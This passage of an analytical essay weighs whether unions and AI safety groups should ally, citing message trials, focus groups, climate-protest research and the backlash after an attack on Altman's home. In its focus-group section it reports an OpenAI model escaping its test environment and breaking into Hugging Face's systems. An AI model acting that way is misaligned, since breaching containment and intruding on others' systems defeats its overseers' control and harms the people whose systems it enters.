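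Another risk is that members find the predictions far-fetched. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a randomized trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. It reports that reading about human extinction did least to make people willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100.

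A real incident may make the danger more believable. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups that reacted to messages about AI in July and August. In the first round, Engagious cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Talk of catastrophe came across as fearmongering. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified.

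Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The first round produced a more useful result for unions. Participants supported policies such as government testing and incident reporting whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a union leader can back a testing law without first persuading members that AI might kill everyone.

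### Do these associations cost influence?

Most of the reputational harms described so far are predictions. No one seems to have measured whether having a partner makes a union lose its members' trust or a safety group lose votes in a legislature.

The months after April 2026 offer a rough test of this risk. The three labor organizations that endorsed the Declaration had appeared on the same list as PauseAI a month before the attack on Altman's home. FLI, which organized the Declaration, is PauseAI's largest funder, according to Goldman. Yet in September Shuler, Weingarten and Crabtree-Ireland spoke at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly. Public support for independent safety standards was also very high in that month's Quinnipiac poll. If the attack did lasting damage, it wasn't enough to keep union leaders away or turn the public against regulation. But the summer's AI incidents may have hidden some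 damage by making the movement's warnings seem more reasonable.

Research on climate protest suggests that extreme tactics hurt the group that uses them more than its cause. In experiments described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), people were less supportive of groups that staged extreme protests. But in one experiment, extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than moderate protests did.

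Moderate groups can even benefit from radical tactics. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports surveys taken before and after a campaign in which Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. After the attack on Altman's home, Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, similarly told Duffy that the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticized its fringe.

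These findings are a weak guide to the effects of violence, since blocking a road is very different from attacking someone's home. They also depend on the public being able to tell the moderates from the radicals. Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil were clearly different organizations, but PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and both had to answer questions about the same man. A nurses' union might look more moderate beside PauseAI if each campaigned separately, but lose that advantage if they shared a platform and a logo.

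The news article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* suggests that companies' attacks on safety groups may be a sign that the groups are gaining influence.

### The cost of staying apart

McCoy warns that safety advocates will be left out if they avoid politics. Avoiding politics also puts their reputation at risk, because others will decide what the public thinks the cause is about. Transformer argues that safety advocates' preference for working behind closed doors left room for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals. If a safety group avoids unions to protect its image, most voters may know its cause only from Lehane's description.

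PauseAI also argues that a peaceful movement helps prevent violence, because frightened people look for something to do and, without such a movement, some will act alone with nobody to urge restraint. Lubrano similarly told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can fuel resentment and push a few toward extreme behavior. He cited the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after their complaints about machinery went unheard. But a peaceful organization may calm some people without reaching everyone. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had found PauseAI's server, and a moderator had warned him.

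Unions have less to lose by staying out of an alliance, since they already have members, money and lawmakers' attention. Their main risk would be leaving frontier safety to groups that may not think about workers at all. SB 53, for example, lost its whistleblower protection for contractors.

### Ways to limit the risk

A single-issue letter, such as the 2025 one against federal preemption, gives critics the least to criticize. But signatories can't choose which names a journalist puts first. Dawn opened its story on the Declaration by describing a coalition "spanning US conservative figure Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups", so a union member reading it would have seen Bannon's name before any mention of unions.

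Groups can also publish their reservations, as Project Liberty Institute did directly below its name on the Declaration. A union could use the same method to separate itself from predictions about extinction:

> The union supports independent testing of the most capable AI models. It takes no position on how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

Few newspaper readers would see such a note, but the union could show it to a member who complained, or to a legislator who assumed the union wanted a ban on superintelligence.

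Separate organizations offer less protection in practice than they do formally. A group can truthfully say that it is a different organization, but people will still ask. PauseAI US is distinct from the global PauseAI, which owned the chat server, yet reporters asked Elmore about the attack when she landed in Washington, where she was preparing a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. Even FLI confused the AFL-CIO Tech Institute with the AFL-CIO itself.

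Before they announce anything, partners can prepare for trouble by checking each other's public statements, disclosing who pays for joint work, and agreeing that each speaks only for itself. They could also write down what would end the partnership, such as a refusal to condemn violence. In Sherman's case, one forum commenter thought that if the center was going to fire him for such remarks, it shouldn't have hired him. Listening to more of his podcast before hiring him would have taken the center a few hours.
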